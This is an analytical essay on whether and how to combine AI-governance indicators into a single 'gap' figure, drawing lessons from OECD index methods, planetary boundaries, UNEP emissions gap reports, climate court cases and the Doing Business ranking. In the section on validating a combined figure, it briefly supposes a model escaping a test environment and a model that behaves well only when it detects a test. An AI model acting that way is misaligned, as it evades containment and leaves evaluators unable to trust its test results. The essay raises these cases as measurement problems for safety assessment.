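A regulator may take a week too long to withdraw a faulty model, employ 20 too few specialists and have no channel for reporting incidents. The sceptic doubts that anyone can add such shortfalls together. People who want to measure safeguards or capacity can reply that indices routinely combine unlike things, and that UNEP does so too. Its reports use a weighting that counts a tonne of methane as roughly 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

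The weight used to convert methane into its carbon dioxide equivalent has a physical basis, but no measurement shows how many auditors are worth one successful red-team test. Anyone who adds up AI indicators therefore has to choose the weights, and the choice affects the size of the gap.

The standard guide to composite indices is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It describes a long-running dispute. "Aggregators" believe that a single figure can capture something real and will get the attention of journalists and policymakers. "Non-aggregators" would stop at a well-chosen set of indicators, because they consider the weights used to combine them arbitrary. The handbook takes neither side, but its advice shows where a combined AI gap could go wrong.

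### Putting indicators on one scale

Before combining indicators, analysts have to convert them to a common scale, a step known as normalisation. One common method gives the lowest country 0 and the highest 1:

Score = (value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

Scores that depend on which countries are in the sample suit a ranking better than a gap report. If the leading country drops out, almost every other country's score rises. A gap report has to measure the distance to a fixed reference, such as a target with a deadline. The simplest way is to divide what a country has by what it needs.

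Even when each score is simply the actual value divided by the required one, the gap depends on how the indicators are expressed. Suppose a standard requires filters that stop 99 per cent of attempts at misuse, 50 auditors, and a prompt response to every reported incident. The filters stop 90 per cent of attempts, there are 20 auditors, and the regulator responds promptly to 75 per cent of incidents. The scores are 0.91, 0.40 and 0.75, which average 0.69, so the gap is 31 per cent. An analyst could instead score the filters by the attempts they let through, dividing the 1 per cent allowed by the actual 10 per cent to get 0.10. The average would then fall to 0.42 and the gap would rise to 58 per cent, although the filters have not changed.

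### Weights and compensation

Most indices then take a weighted average:

Combined score = (weight₁ × score₁) + (weight₂ × score₂) + …, with weights that add up to 1

The OECD describes weights as essentially value judgements, whatever method produces them. Equal weights are also a judgement. If one area has four indicators and another has three, weighting every indicator equally makes the first area count for a third more. Two indicators that measure nearly the same thing can also count it twice.

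Analysts can weight the indicators by asking experts to divide a fixed number of points among them, but the OECD warns that this works for at most 10–12 indicators, and the 24-country study of AI governance has 22. The experts may also give more points to what they consider urgent than to what is important in the long run. For its own policy indices, the OECD starts from an agreed concept and consults expert groups on the variables and weights, so this method would also require some of the agreement that AI lacks.

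The handbook tests five weighting methods on 23 countries in the Technology Achievement Index, a UN measure of how well countries create and use technology. Finland comes first or joint first under all five. Norway comes fifth when each country gets the weights most favourable to it, and sixteenth when experts set the weights by comparing indicators in pairs.

In a weighted average, the weights also determine how much of a gain on one indicator offsets a loss on another. If incident reporting has a weight of 0.2 and standards a weight of 0.1, a country can make up for losing 10 points on incident reporting by gaining 20 on standards. An expert who called reporting twice as important as standards probably didn't mean that more standards could replace it.

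This is what the OECD calls compensation, and its own example is an extreme one. One country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators, and another scores 6 on all of them. Both average 6, although the first is failing on three of the four. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the fourth root, separates them:

(21 × 1 × 1 × 1)^¼ = 2.14

(6 × 6 × 6 × 6)^¼ = 6

The geometric mean also gives countries more reason to work on their weak points. The first country would raise its result by 19 per cent by improving one of its scores from 1 to 2, while the second would gain only 4 per cent by improving a score from 6 to 7. But a single score of zero makes the result zero, so a country that lacked only incident reporting would get the same result as a country that scored zero on every indicator.

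Analysts can prevent high scores on some indicators from compensating for low scores on others by comparing countries in pairs and checking which one does better on each indicator. The OECD's version of this method uses the order of the scores but ignores the distances between them, so it produces a ranking, which is of little use for reporting a gap. Another option is a weakest-part rule, which takes the lowest score as the overall result.

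### The 24-country study in one number

The World Internet Conference did not combine its results, but its six summary percentages show the effect of doing so. Each is the share of assessments that placed a country in one of the top two tiers. The last column shows the gap if every country is required to reach those tiers on every indicator.

| Area | Indicators | Share in top two tiers | Gap (percentage points) |
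|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 4 | 51% | 49 |
| Monitoring, early warning and response | 3 | 44% | 56 |
| Coordination and capacity building | 4 | 41% | 59 |
| Verification and compliance | 3 | 36% | 64 |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 4 | 34% | 66 |
| Accountability and ecosystem governance | 4 | 27% | 73 |

The next table combines them in several ways.

| Rule | Combined share | Gap (percentage points) |
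|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the six areas | 39% | 61 |
| Plain average of the 22 indicators | 39% | 61 |
| Geometric mean of the six areas | 38% | 62 |
| Half the weight on institutions, the rest shared equally | 44% | 56 |
| Half the weight on accountability, the rest shared equally | 34% | 66 |
| Weakest area | 27% | 73 |
| Weakest indicator | 21% | 79 |

The weights matter less here than opponents of combining the indicators might expect, because the six shares are fairly close together. A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest shares, so no set of weights could produce a gap outside 49–73 points. About nine in ten sets of random weights would put the combined share between roughly 36 and 42 per cent. The weights would matter more for a single country that was excellent in one area and had nothing in another.

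The weakest-part rule has a much larger effect, and its result depends on how finely the assessor divides the parts. Accountability is the weakest of the six areas at 27 per cent, but only five of the 24 countries, or 21 per cent, reach the top two tiers on the weakest single indicators, which include controls on deployment. In the table of areas, the 34 per cent for technical safety partly hides the weakness in deployment controls, because 11 countries do well on safety research.

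The result also depends on whether the assessor applies the weakest-part rule before or after combining the countries. The 27 per cent describes the weakest area across all 24 countries, but an individual country may be weakest in another area. If six countries each did badly in a different one of six areas and well in the other five, every area would have a share of 83 per cent, so the rule would also give 83 per cent. If the assessor applied the rule to each country first, all six would fail.

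Raising the pass mark could change the gap more than any of these choices. A country reaches tier A on laws and policies if it has one AI-specific law or rule, even one not yet in force, and one investigation or decision about a specific AI product. To reach the top tier, S, it needs a cross-sectoral AI law, binding duties for general-purpose or similar models, rules on AI-generated content, a national strategy, ethical principles and a decision about a specific product. If a third of the assessments that now pass also met the conditions for tier S, requiring S would cut the combined share from 39 to 13 per cent and widen the gap from 61 to 87 percentage points.

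A higher pass mark can also change which area looks worst. If a fifth of the passing assessments for institutions were in tier S, compared with half of those for accountability, institutions would fall to 10 per cent and accountability only to about 14 per cent. Any single pass mark also hides progress below it. A country can do a lot of work to rise from tier D to tier B without changing the gap.

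Whether an average or a weakest-part rule is better depends on whether strength in one capacity can make up for weakness in another. If a country has few testers of its own but can use a neighbour's, strong coordination makes up for weak testing, and an average is reasonable. Other capacities cannot replace one another. The World Internet Conference lists both monitoring and deployment controls among the capacities that help prevent misuse. Sixteen countries do well on monitoring and five on deployment controls, an average of 44 per cent. But averaging would overstate the protection of a government that can spot a dangerous model but cannot restrict it. A single rule for all 22 indicators would therefore be wrong for some of them.

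### Separate gaps side by side

Assessors can also leave the gaps separate. For the environment, the planetary boundaries framework sets a separate limit for each of nine processes that keep the Earth stable, including the climate, fresh water and the ozone layer. The *Planetary Health Check* (2026), an annual report from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) in Germany, found that people had pushed seven of the nine beyond their limits.

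To set the limits, scientists choose one or two measurable quantities for each process, called control variables. They use the Holocene, the relatively stable period since the last ice age, as a guide to safe conditions, and estimate the range over which the risk of serious change rises. They put the boundary at the cautious end of that range and a high-risk line at the other end. For carbon dioxide, the boundary is 350 parts per million and the high-risk line is 450. The level in the 2025 report was 423, according to Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries breached as oceans cross dangerous threshold*. The rating for climate change also depends on a second control variable, the extra energy that human activity traps in the atmosphere.

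The count of breached planetary boundaries is easy to remember but is a poor measure of severity. IEMA's *Six out of nine planetary boundaries breached, scientists warn* reported that the first annual check, in 2024, found six breaches. The seventh came in 2025, when a measure of how easily sea creatures can build shells fell to 2.84, just below the limit of 2.86, and it counts as much as any other breach. In 2026 the count stayed at seven, although We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* (2026) reports that all seven were at their worst recorded levels. A global figure can also hide local failures. Fine-particle air pollution is within its global limit but at unsafe levels in some regions.

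PIK therefore publishes more than the count. *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (Sangomla, 2026) lists four processes in the high-risk zone: climate change, damage to the living world, disrupted nutrient cycles, and synthetic substances such as plastics. Land use, fresh water and ocean acidification are in the zone of increasing risk. An online companion, Globaïa's *Planetary Health Check 2026* (2026), shows 14 "vital signs", each on a scale from safe to high risk. Even so, the 2025 edition also placed the planet as a whole at the upper end of the "danger zone", according to Population Connection's *Pushing closer to catastrophe*.

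In 2012 Ted Nordhaus, Michael Shellenberger and Linus Blomqvist of the Breakthrough Institute, an American environmental think tank, argued that six of the framework's nine processes have no global tipping point, so a worldwide limit on them is arbitrary. The effects of clearing a forest, for example, depend heavily on where the forest is. In 2018 the ecologists José Montoya, Ian Donohue and Stuart Pimm objected that the boundary for biodiversity lacked evidence and could encourage people to think that damage below it was harmless.

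Defenders reply that a boundary marks rising risk, and IEMA notes that a breach does not mean drastic change overnight. This answers the complaint about tipping points fairly well, but scientists must still judge where in a range of rising risk to draw the line and which limits to include. Globaïa (2026) describes a proposal for a tenth boundary, for ice and snow. If scientists adopted it, the count of breached boundaries would become seven or eight out of ten with no change in the planet.

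An AI report could borrow this way of presenting results more easily than the way of setting limits, because AI assessors have no equivalent of the Holocene to show what safe conditions look like. A bare count would also be as sensitive to the pass mark as an average. At least half of the 24 countries reach the top two tiers on five of the 22 indicators, but raising the pass mark to two thirds of countries reduces the count to two. A table of separate gaps avoids this problem because readers can see each distance. It is harder to fit into a headline, but officials can use it to decide whether to hire testers or write a law.

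### A required level that rises with capability

Filters that are adequate for today's models may not be adequate for next year's. The World Internet Conference defines frontier AI by its capabilities and sets no fixed limit on size or computing power, because the frontier moves. It also plans to publish its report every year. If the standard for tier A were higher in the next edition, the shares could fall even though every country had improved. The OECD advises keeping weights constant to follow a trend and changing them to set new priorities, and the same advice applies to these standards. A gap report has to do both, so its assessors would need to show results under the old and new standards, as UNEP did in 2026.

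They would also have to decide what to tie the required level to. Suppose a standard requires filters that stop 99 per cent of misuse attempts once a model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. A model gains that ability on 1 March, when its filters stop 90 per cent. The developer raises this to 99 per cent on 1 September.

| How the assessor states the gap | Result |
|---|---|
| Shortfall on a fixed date, 31 December | 0 |
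| Shortfall when the model reaches the threshold | 9 percentage points |
| Delay between the threshold and the safeguard | 6 months |

Measuring the gap on a fixed date suits promises with deadlines and makes countries and companies easy to compare. But in this example the annual report would show no gap after a year in which the model was poorly protected for six months. Tying the gap to the threshold measures the shortfall when it first matters, and nobody has to predict when that will be. But this doesn't show how long the shortfall lasted, and an assessor can only publish the gap once the model has arrived.

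The delay shows how long people were exposed, in months, a unit everyone understands. It is easy to understate because it is counted from when somebody discovers that the model has reached the threshold. If the developer in the example did not test its model until 1 June, the recorded delay would be three months instead of six. If a safeguard is still missing when the report comes out, the assessor can only give a minimum delay. Months can be added, but six months without filters against help with biological weapons is far worse than six months without a transparency report, so averaging the delays would again raise the problem of how to weight them.

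Delays are most useful when models keep improving. Suppose models reach a new threshold every 12 months, each safeguard takes 15 months to build, and the team can work on only one at a time.

| Threshold | Reached in month | Safeguard ready in month | Delay (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Second | 12 | 30 | 18 |
| Third | 24 | 45 | 21 |

The gap shrinks steadily and closes in month 45 if an assessor counts only these three safeguards. If the list grows with each new threshold, the developer is one safeguard short on each of the three completion dates, because models have reached a fourth threshold by month 45. Only the delay shows that the developer is falling further behind. An assessor could publish the delay for each threshold and the shortfall when models reached it, and keep fixed dates for promises such as hiring an auditor by the end of the year.

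### Evidence that a combined figure tracks risk

A combined figure would be easier to defend if it predicted harm. The OECD recommends comparing an index with a measurable quantity it should be related to. For example, differences in the Technology Achievement Index account for about 47 per cent of the variation in income per person among OECD countries. The OECD cautions that such a correlation does not show which causes which, and that an index may include part of what it is supposed to predict.

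That overlap would be a serious problem for AI because, as with recorded COVID-19 deaths, better reporting would raise both a country's score and its count of incidents. Researchers would need evidence of harm that does not depend on official reports, such as surveys of fraud victims, insurance claims or the results of surprise exercises. They would also have to account for how widely people in each country use AI.

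The most convincing test of a combined gap would be whether it predicts serious incidents. Assessors would publish the scores and weights first, and other researchers would later check whether countries or developers with smaller gaps had fewer serious incidents and contained them faster. The combined figure would have to predict these outcomes better than its best single component does, and better than national income, since richer countries tend to score higher anyway. If deployment controls alone predicted them just as well, there would be no reason to add the other 21 indicators. The result should also hold under other reasonable weights, and a country's incidents should become rarer or milder after its score improves. The Global Health Security Index failed a simpler version of this test during the COVID-19 pandemic.

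Small samples would make this difficult. With 24 countries, researchers can distinguish a correlation from chance at the usual standard only if it is stronger than about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 12 developers, it has to exceed about 0.58. Several years of data would help, although the models would change in the meantime.

The most serious risks may never produce enough cases to study. Researchers could instead count near misses, such as a model that got out of a test environment before staff stopped it, and check whether a smaller gap goes with fewer of them. This assumes that whatever prevents near misses also prevents catastrophes, which is plausible for a stolen model or a failed filter. The assumption is much less certain for a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test, because such a model could produce no near misses.

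## Whether publishing a gap changes behaviour

An index that doesn't predict harm could still be worth publishing if it led governments or companies to do more. Someone who expects a gap report to change behaviour a lot will accept a rougher figure than someone who expects no change.

A published gap could change behaviour in several ways. Voters who learn that their government is breaking a promise may put pressure on it. Ministers may dislike seeing their country rated below its neighbours. Campaigners can cite the figure in court, and officials can use the required level as a guide when they draft the next pledge. UNEP and the Climate Action Tracker have published their assessments for more than 15 years, so there is a long record to examine.

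### Projected warming since 2010

In 2010 UNEP's assessors estimated that the Copenhagen pledges could lead to between 2.5°C and 5°C of warming by 2100, depending mostly on what governments did after 2020. The table shows how the projections have changed. In the 2015 row, the pledge figure comes from an article on UNEP's 2025 report in the Vietnamese magazine *Tạp chí Môi trường*. The figure for the policies of the time is a later UNEP estimate reported by Carbon Brief, and the Tracker's figure comes from NewClimate Institute's *Little change in warming outlook now for four years* (2025).

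| Year of report | UNEP: pledges (°C) | UNEP: current policies (°C) | Tracker: current policies (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2.5–5 | – | – |
| 2015 | 3–3.5 | just below 4 | 3.6 |
| 2022 | 2.4–2.6 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| 2023 | 2.5–2.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 2024 | 2.6–2.8 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| 2025 | 2.3–2.5 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 2026 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.7 |

Projected warming under current policies has fallen by about 1°C since the Paris Agreement. In the Tracker's series, all of that fall had happened by 2021, when the projection was already 2.7°C. The reports came out every year before and after 2021, so they cannot by themselves explain either the improvement or the stall that followed.

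Many of the smaller changes in projected warming have little to do with governments. UNEP's figure for current policies rose from 2.8°C to 3.1°C in two years and then fell back to 2.8°C, while the Tracker's stayed within a tenth of a degree. New data explain most of the Tracker's rise in 2026. UNEP attributes the worse outlook for pledges in 2026 partly to the American withdrawal and partly to revised estimates of past emissions, according to ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026).

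Tibrewal, Tanaka and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent framework to assess the revision of climate pledges*, estimated warming under the same unconditional pledges using two climate calculation methods, and got 1.96°C with one and 2.14°C with the other. They also estimated that warming would fall by about 0.1°C if every country made its 2030 target a tenth stronger. The choice of method therefore changed the estimate by almost twice as much as the stronger targets would.

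Revisions of this size are too small to explain a fall of a whole degree, unless most of them went in the same direction. Analysts could check by running the policies of 2015 through today's models. Without that check, the long-term trend is reasonably good evidence of progress, but a change of one or two tenths of a degree from one report to the next is not.

### The pledges for 2035

The latest round of NDCs gave governments a chance to respond to the gap. They had until February 2025 to submit targets for 2035, and 95 per cent of countries missed the deadline, according to Carbon Brief. The Potsdam Institute's *Lacklustre new 2035 climate targets barely make a dent in temperature projections* (2025) reports that 60 parties had submitted or announced targets by the end of September. By the end of March 2026, 104 of the 180 parties with an active NDC (58 per cent) had submitted a 2035 target.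 About two thirds of all countries had done so by October 2026, 20 months after the deadline.

The targets were weak as well as late. *The new NDCs for 2035* (2026), by the Dutch government's environmental assessment agency, PBL, examined the targets of 14 G20 economies. Only eight were in line with the country's own net-zero target, and only five matched any of PBL's benchmarks for 1.5°C, which were based on cost or on one of several principles of fairness. PBL also found that if governments met all their targets, the gap would be larger in 2035 than in 2030.

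Few governments improved their earlier promises. Climate Action Tracker's *Little change in warming outlook for four years* (2025) found that almost none of the 40 governments it follows had updated their 2030 targets. UNEP, which counted more countries, found that 13 had updated theirs, but together they produce less than 1 per cent of global emissions.

The first global stocktake, an official review that ended in December 2023, was meant to guide this round of pledges. Governments agreed in it to call on countries to move away from fossil fuels, but Carbon Brief found that only a third of the new plans submitted by September 2025 expressed support for doing so.

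In November 2026 the Climate Action Tracker concluded that collective action had stalled for five years in a row. However, the global total combines large changes in opposite directions. In UNEP's 2025 report, lower emissions projections for China and several other countries more than offset the increase expected from American policy reversals. The global figure could therefore look much the same whether the gap reports influenced some governments or none.

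### What would have happened without the reports

The record cannot show how much the reports achieved, because nobody knows what governments would have done without them. Projected warming fell from 3.6°C to 2.7°C. If it would have fallen to 2.8°C without the reports, they helped achieve the last tenth of a degree, but if it would have fallen to 2.7°C anyway, they made no difference. Similarly, five years of stalled progress could mean that the reports failed or that they kept the outlook from getting worse.

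The NewClimate Institute argues that the Paris Agreement prompted national reforms that would probably not have happened otherwise. That is plausible, but the fall in projected warming doesn't prove it, and gap reports are only one part of the system the treaty created. Solar and wind power also grew faster than the most optimistic forecasts, as UNEP notes in the summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). A government may replace coal with solar panels because they are cheaper, whatever its rating.

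Comparing countries does not show whether publishing a gap changes behaviour either. UNEP's global figure reaches every country at once, so there is no comparison group. The Tracker rates only some countries, but these are mainly large emitters, which differ from the rest in many other ways. Assessors and campaigners also criticise the worst performers most. If those countries continue to perform badly, criticism will appear to be linked to failure even if it helped a little.

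### Criticism and public opinion

Experiments avoid this difficulty because the researchers decide at random who hears the criticism. For *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, Tingley and Tomz surveyed national samples in the United States. Every participant read about a future in which the country had joined the Paris Agreement and pledged to cut its emissions by 25 per cent. The researchers varied whether the government kept the pledge, whether other countries criticised it, which countries did so and how the government replied. They then asked participants whether they approved of the government's actions.

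Foreign criticism made people more supportive of keeping the pledge mainly when the government had made some progress but fallen short. It made little difference when the government had done nothing or had kept its promise in full. Tingley and Tomz suggest that people have mixed feelings about a half-kept promise and are therefore easier to persuade, while most already disapprove of a government that makes no effort.

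Governments can also limit the damage easily. An apology with a promise to do better removed much, but not all, of the effect of criticism, while defiance achieved little. Criticism from allies was not significantly more effective than criticism from other countries. Democrats and independents responded to criticism more than Republicans did, so a change of government can change how much it matters.

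These results give more reason to measure an implementation gap than an ambition gap. The participants were judging whether a government had kept its promise. If it had, foreign criticism barely changed their views, even though a kept promise can still be far too small. On the Tracker's figures, most of the global shortfall comes from governments promising too little.

Voluntary promises may still be useful because they can create some of the public support that a gap report later draws on. An earlier experiment in *International Commitments and Domestic Opinion* (Tingley, 2019) found that Americans were much more supportive of policies to control emissions in scenarios where their government had joined the Paris Agreement. But both sets of experiments measured opinions about imagined situations in one country, and a government can ignore public opinion.

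People who take part in the UN climate talks are fairly optimistic that public criticism works. UC San Diego's *Naming and shaming can be effective to get countries to act* describes a survey of more than 800 diplomatic and scientific experts who had registered for UN climate conferences. Of these, 77 per cent supported using the Paris Agreement's reporting system to compare countries' efforts, and 57 per cent expected naming and shaming to have a substantial effect. Emily Carlton, one of the researchers, told KPBS (2023) that naming and shaming was most likely to work in countries with strong institutions. The respondents are well informed, but they have devoted years to a process that relies on this kind of pressure.

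Some evidence also comes from actual laws. Researchers used software to find news reports from 1990 to 2020 in which international campaign groups criticised governments over climate change. New climate laws tended to follow criticism, particularly in countries that depended heavily on trade and had committed to international climate agreements. The researchers could not rule out that many of these laws were weak. Campaigners may also criticise a government most when a law is already under discussion, which would make their influence look greater than it was.

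### Gap figures in court

Unlike voters and neighbouring countries, a judge can order a government to act. Torres Gunfaus and colleagues explain that the Paris Agreement's shared metrics should make it easier to hold governments legally liable at home.

The first major success was the case that Urgenda, a Dutch environmental foundation, brought against the Netherlands. In June 2015 a court in The Hague ordered the government to cut emissions to at least 25 per cent below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. Existing policies would have cut them by 14–17 per cent, which was 8–11 percentage points too little. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the order in December 2019.

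The judges cited UNEP's gap reports as evidence that countries' combined pledges were too small. But a global gap doesn't show how much any one country must cut, so they took the required level from the IPCC. It had reported in 2007 that developed countries as a group would need to cut emissions by 25–40 per cent by 2020 for a reasonable chance of keeping warming below 2°C. The court ordered the Dutch government to meet the minimum of 25 per cent. The government had itself aimed for 30 per cent until a few years earlier, which helped Urgenda's case.

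The government then closed a coal-fired power station early and limited the output of others. Emissions in 2020 were about 25 per cent below their 1990 level. The pandemic and a mild winter contributed to the fall, so the court order does not account for all of it, but the early closure was a direct result of the case.

Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in March 2021 that the country's climate law left too much of the emissions cuts until after 2030. The judges used an estimate of Germany's remaining carbon budget by an expert council that advises the government. Within months, parliament raised the 2030 target from a 55 per cent cut to 65 per cent, the target that the Tracker now rates. The court had not required this particular change. The EU had recently adopted a stricter target and a German election was approaching, so the ruling was probably one cause among several.

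British officials calculated that the policies they could quantify would deliver about 95 per cent of the cuts needed to meet the country's legal limit on emissions for 2033–37. The government did not publish that figure in its net-zero strategy. In a case that centred on this gap, the High Court ruled the strategy unlawful in July 2022 and ordered a more detailed plan. The government published one in March 2023, and in May 2024 the court ruled that plan unlawful too.

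In each case the judges needed a legal basis for the required level. British judges had one in an act of Parliament, while Dutch and German judges derived the level from broader legal duties and scientific evidence. If a law requires a developer to follow its own safety framework, an AI gap report could serve as evidence in the same way. A percentage that assessors calculated from weights they chose themselves would be much less useful to a judge.

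### The Doing Business ranking

The World Bank's Doing Business report is the best evidence that a public comparison can change government policy. From 2003 the Bank measured how easily a small or medium-sized company could do things such as start up, get a building permit, register property and pay taxes. It later used the combined results to rank economies, eventually covering 190 of them.

Many governments tried to climb the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business ranking. Rush Doshi, Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons found in *The Power of Ranking* (2019) that countries changed their regulations in response to being ranked publicly, and that some reorganised parts of their bureaucracy to do so. Their evidence was data on reforms, an analysis of media coverage, an experiment with American portfolio managers and a case study of India. The Indian government had several ministries work to improve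 its position, and began to rank its own states. India rose from 142nd place in the 2015 edition to 63rd in the 2020 edition.

India's rise in the ranking does not show that doing business became that much easier across the country. The Bank assessed only two Indian cities, Delhi and Mumbai, and mainly looked at what the rules required. In 2015 Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett compared the times in Doing Business with those companies reported in surveys, and found very little connection. Where officials apply the rules selectively, a well-connected company can get a permit in days while another may wait for months. A government could improve its rank by shortening the official procedure without helping either company.

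The ranking's influence also gave governments a reason to pressure the people who produced it. In August 2020 the Bank suspended publication after finding irregularities in the data. Its review concluded that China should have ranked 85th in the 2018 edition instead of 78th. In September 2021 the law firm WilmerHale, which the Bank had hired to investigate, reported that senior leaders had pressed staff to improve China's position while the Bank was seeking support for a capital increase. Kristalina Georgieva, who had been the Bank's chief executive at the time, denied wrongdoing. The Bank discontinued Doing Business that September.

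A ranking can mislead readers even if nobody falsifies the data. In January 2018 Paul Romer, then the World Bank's chief economist, said that Chile had fallen in the ranking because the Bank had changed its methods, not because business conditions had worsened. By then, the falls had already been used for political attacks in Chile. The Bank's successor report, *Business Ready*, first published in 2024, has no single overall ranking.

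A climate or AI gap report would probably have less influence than Doing Business did. Many of the reforms Doing Business encouraged were cheap, such as abolishing a form or a fee, and ministers hoped that a better rank would attract investors. Closing coal mines costs far more and hurts voters. For AI, public scores would probably affect what companies write down more than how they secure their models, because publishing a document is much easier.

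### Public scores and AI policy

The clearest AI example, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, fits that expectation. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford and other universities published the first edition in October 2023. They checked whether ten developers disclosed information on 100 points, such as where their training data came from and how they tested for risks. The average score was 37. For the next edition, in May 2024, they asked 19 companies to send them information directly. Fourteen took part, and the average rose to 58. Each developer disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of nearly 17 points.

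Companies released new information in response to the researchers' requests, which is fairly strong evidence that the exercise changed what they disclosed. The rise of 21 points is weaker evidence, since the second edition covered a different group of companies and left out those that refused to take part. By December 2025 the average had fallen back to about 41, although the researchers had changed many of the questions by then. More disclosure helps outsiders check a company's safeguards, but it doesn't mean the safeguards have improved.

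The case of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is harder to interpret. It published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and said a revised version would follow within three months. In May, The Midas Project, the watchdog that tracked the Seoul commitments, publicly pointed out that xAI had missed its deadline. The company published the revised framework in August. Public criticism may have contributed. But the European Union's rules for general-purpose models took effect the same month, and xAI had just signed the safety chapter of the EU code of practice, which alone would have given it a reason to finish the document.

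Other companies have weakened their frameworks even though outsiders were comparing them. A developer that fears falling behind a rival may decide that a poor grade would do it less harm.

Comparable cases involving governments are hard to find. The White House Accord was a significant change, but much of the pressure for it came from the Hugging Face hack. A score may have more influence after such an incident, when officials want to act and can use an existing list of missing safeguards to decide where to start. Nobody has yet shown that this happened with the accord.

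Assessors could build a randomised trial into an AI gap report, and researchers would learn more from it about the effects of publication than from another decade of global averages. The assessors could evaluate 24 countries, publish the results for a randomly chosen half, and give the other half their results in confidence for the first year. If the first group created more reporting channels or hired more testers that year than the second, publication would be a likely reason. With twelve countries in each group, the trial could detect only a large effect, and some people would object to keeping known weaknesses secret.

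### Resignation

Publishing a large gap every year could also do harm if it led governments to give up. Climate Analytics raised this risk about UNEP's overshoot report, and the Climate Action Tracker says the imminent breach of 1.5°C is no excuse for defeatism.

Research on criticism suggests that publishing a gap could backfire in two ways. Tingley and Tomz cite an argument by Carnegie and Carson that publicising violations can weaken a norm, because people learn how common they are. A minister who reads that nearly every country is behind may feel less embarrassed about being behind too. Work on human rights suggests that foreign criticism can provoke defiance, as citizens rally round their leaders against what they see as an attack on the nation.

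Supporters of pledge and review reply that the process can be useful even when the results disappoint. Berliner, Higham and Setzer (2023) compare the Paris Agreement with the Open Government Partnership, in which 75 national governments make promises about transparency every two years and an independent body reviews them. Many of these promises are unambitious, and governments never carry out some of them. But the deadlines give reformers inside and outside government repeated chances to press their case, put them in contact with one another and spread ideas that other countries copy. Officials have to take part even if their government joined only for appearances.

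This is a good reason not to judge a gap report solely by whether the gap has closed, but the effects may come too slowly. Berliner and colleagues expect similar effects from the global stocktake, but they had evidence only from its first round, and they accept that climate change is too urgent to wait for several five-year cycles. AI developers release new models every few months, so a process that needs a decade to build up reformers would have little influence on most of the models it was meant to make safer.

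How assessors present a gap may affect whether readers give up. António Guterres called 2025's lower projections progress but "nowhere near enough" (Guterres 2025, *With Costs Falling, Investments Rising, Renewables Are ‘Rewriting the Rules’ of Energy*). UNEP likewise publishes opportunities for faster cuts alongside its gap, and Rogelj described the 2026 findings as "sobering but actionable". Nobody has established that this framing keeps readers from giving up, but the American experiments give some support to singling out governments that have started but not finished. An AI regulator that has a reporting channel but no staff to investigate reports would find "hire six investigators by June" more useful than a failing grade for the whole world.
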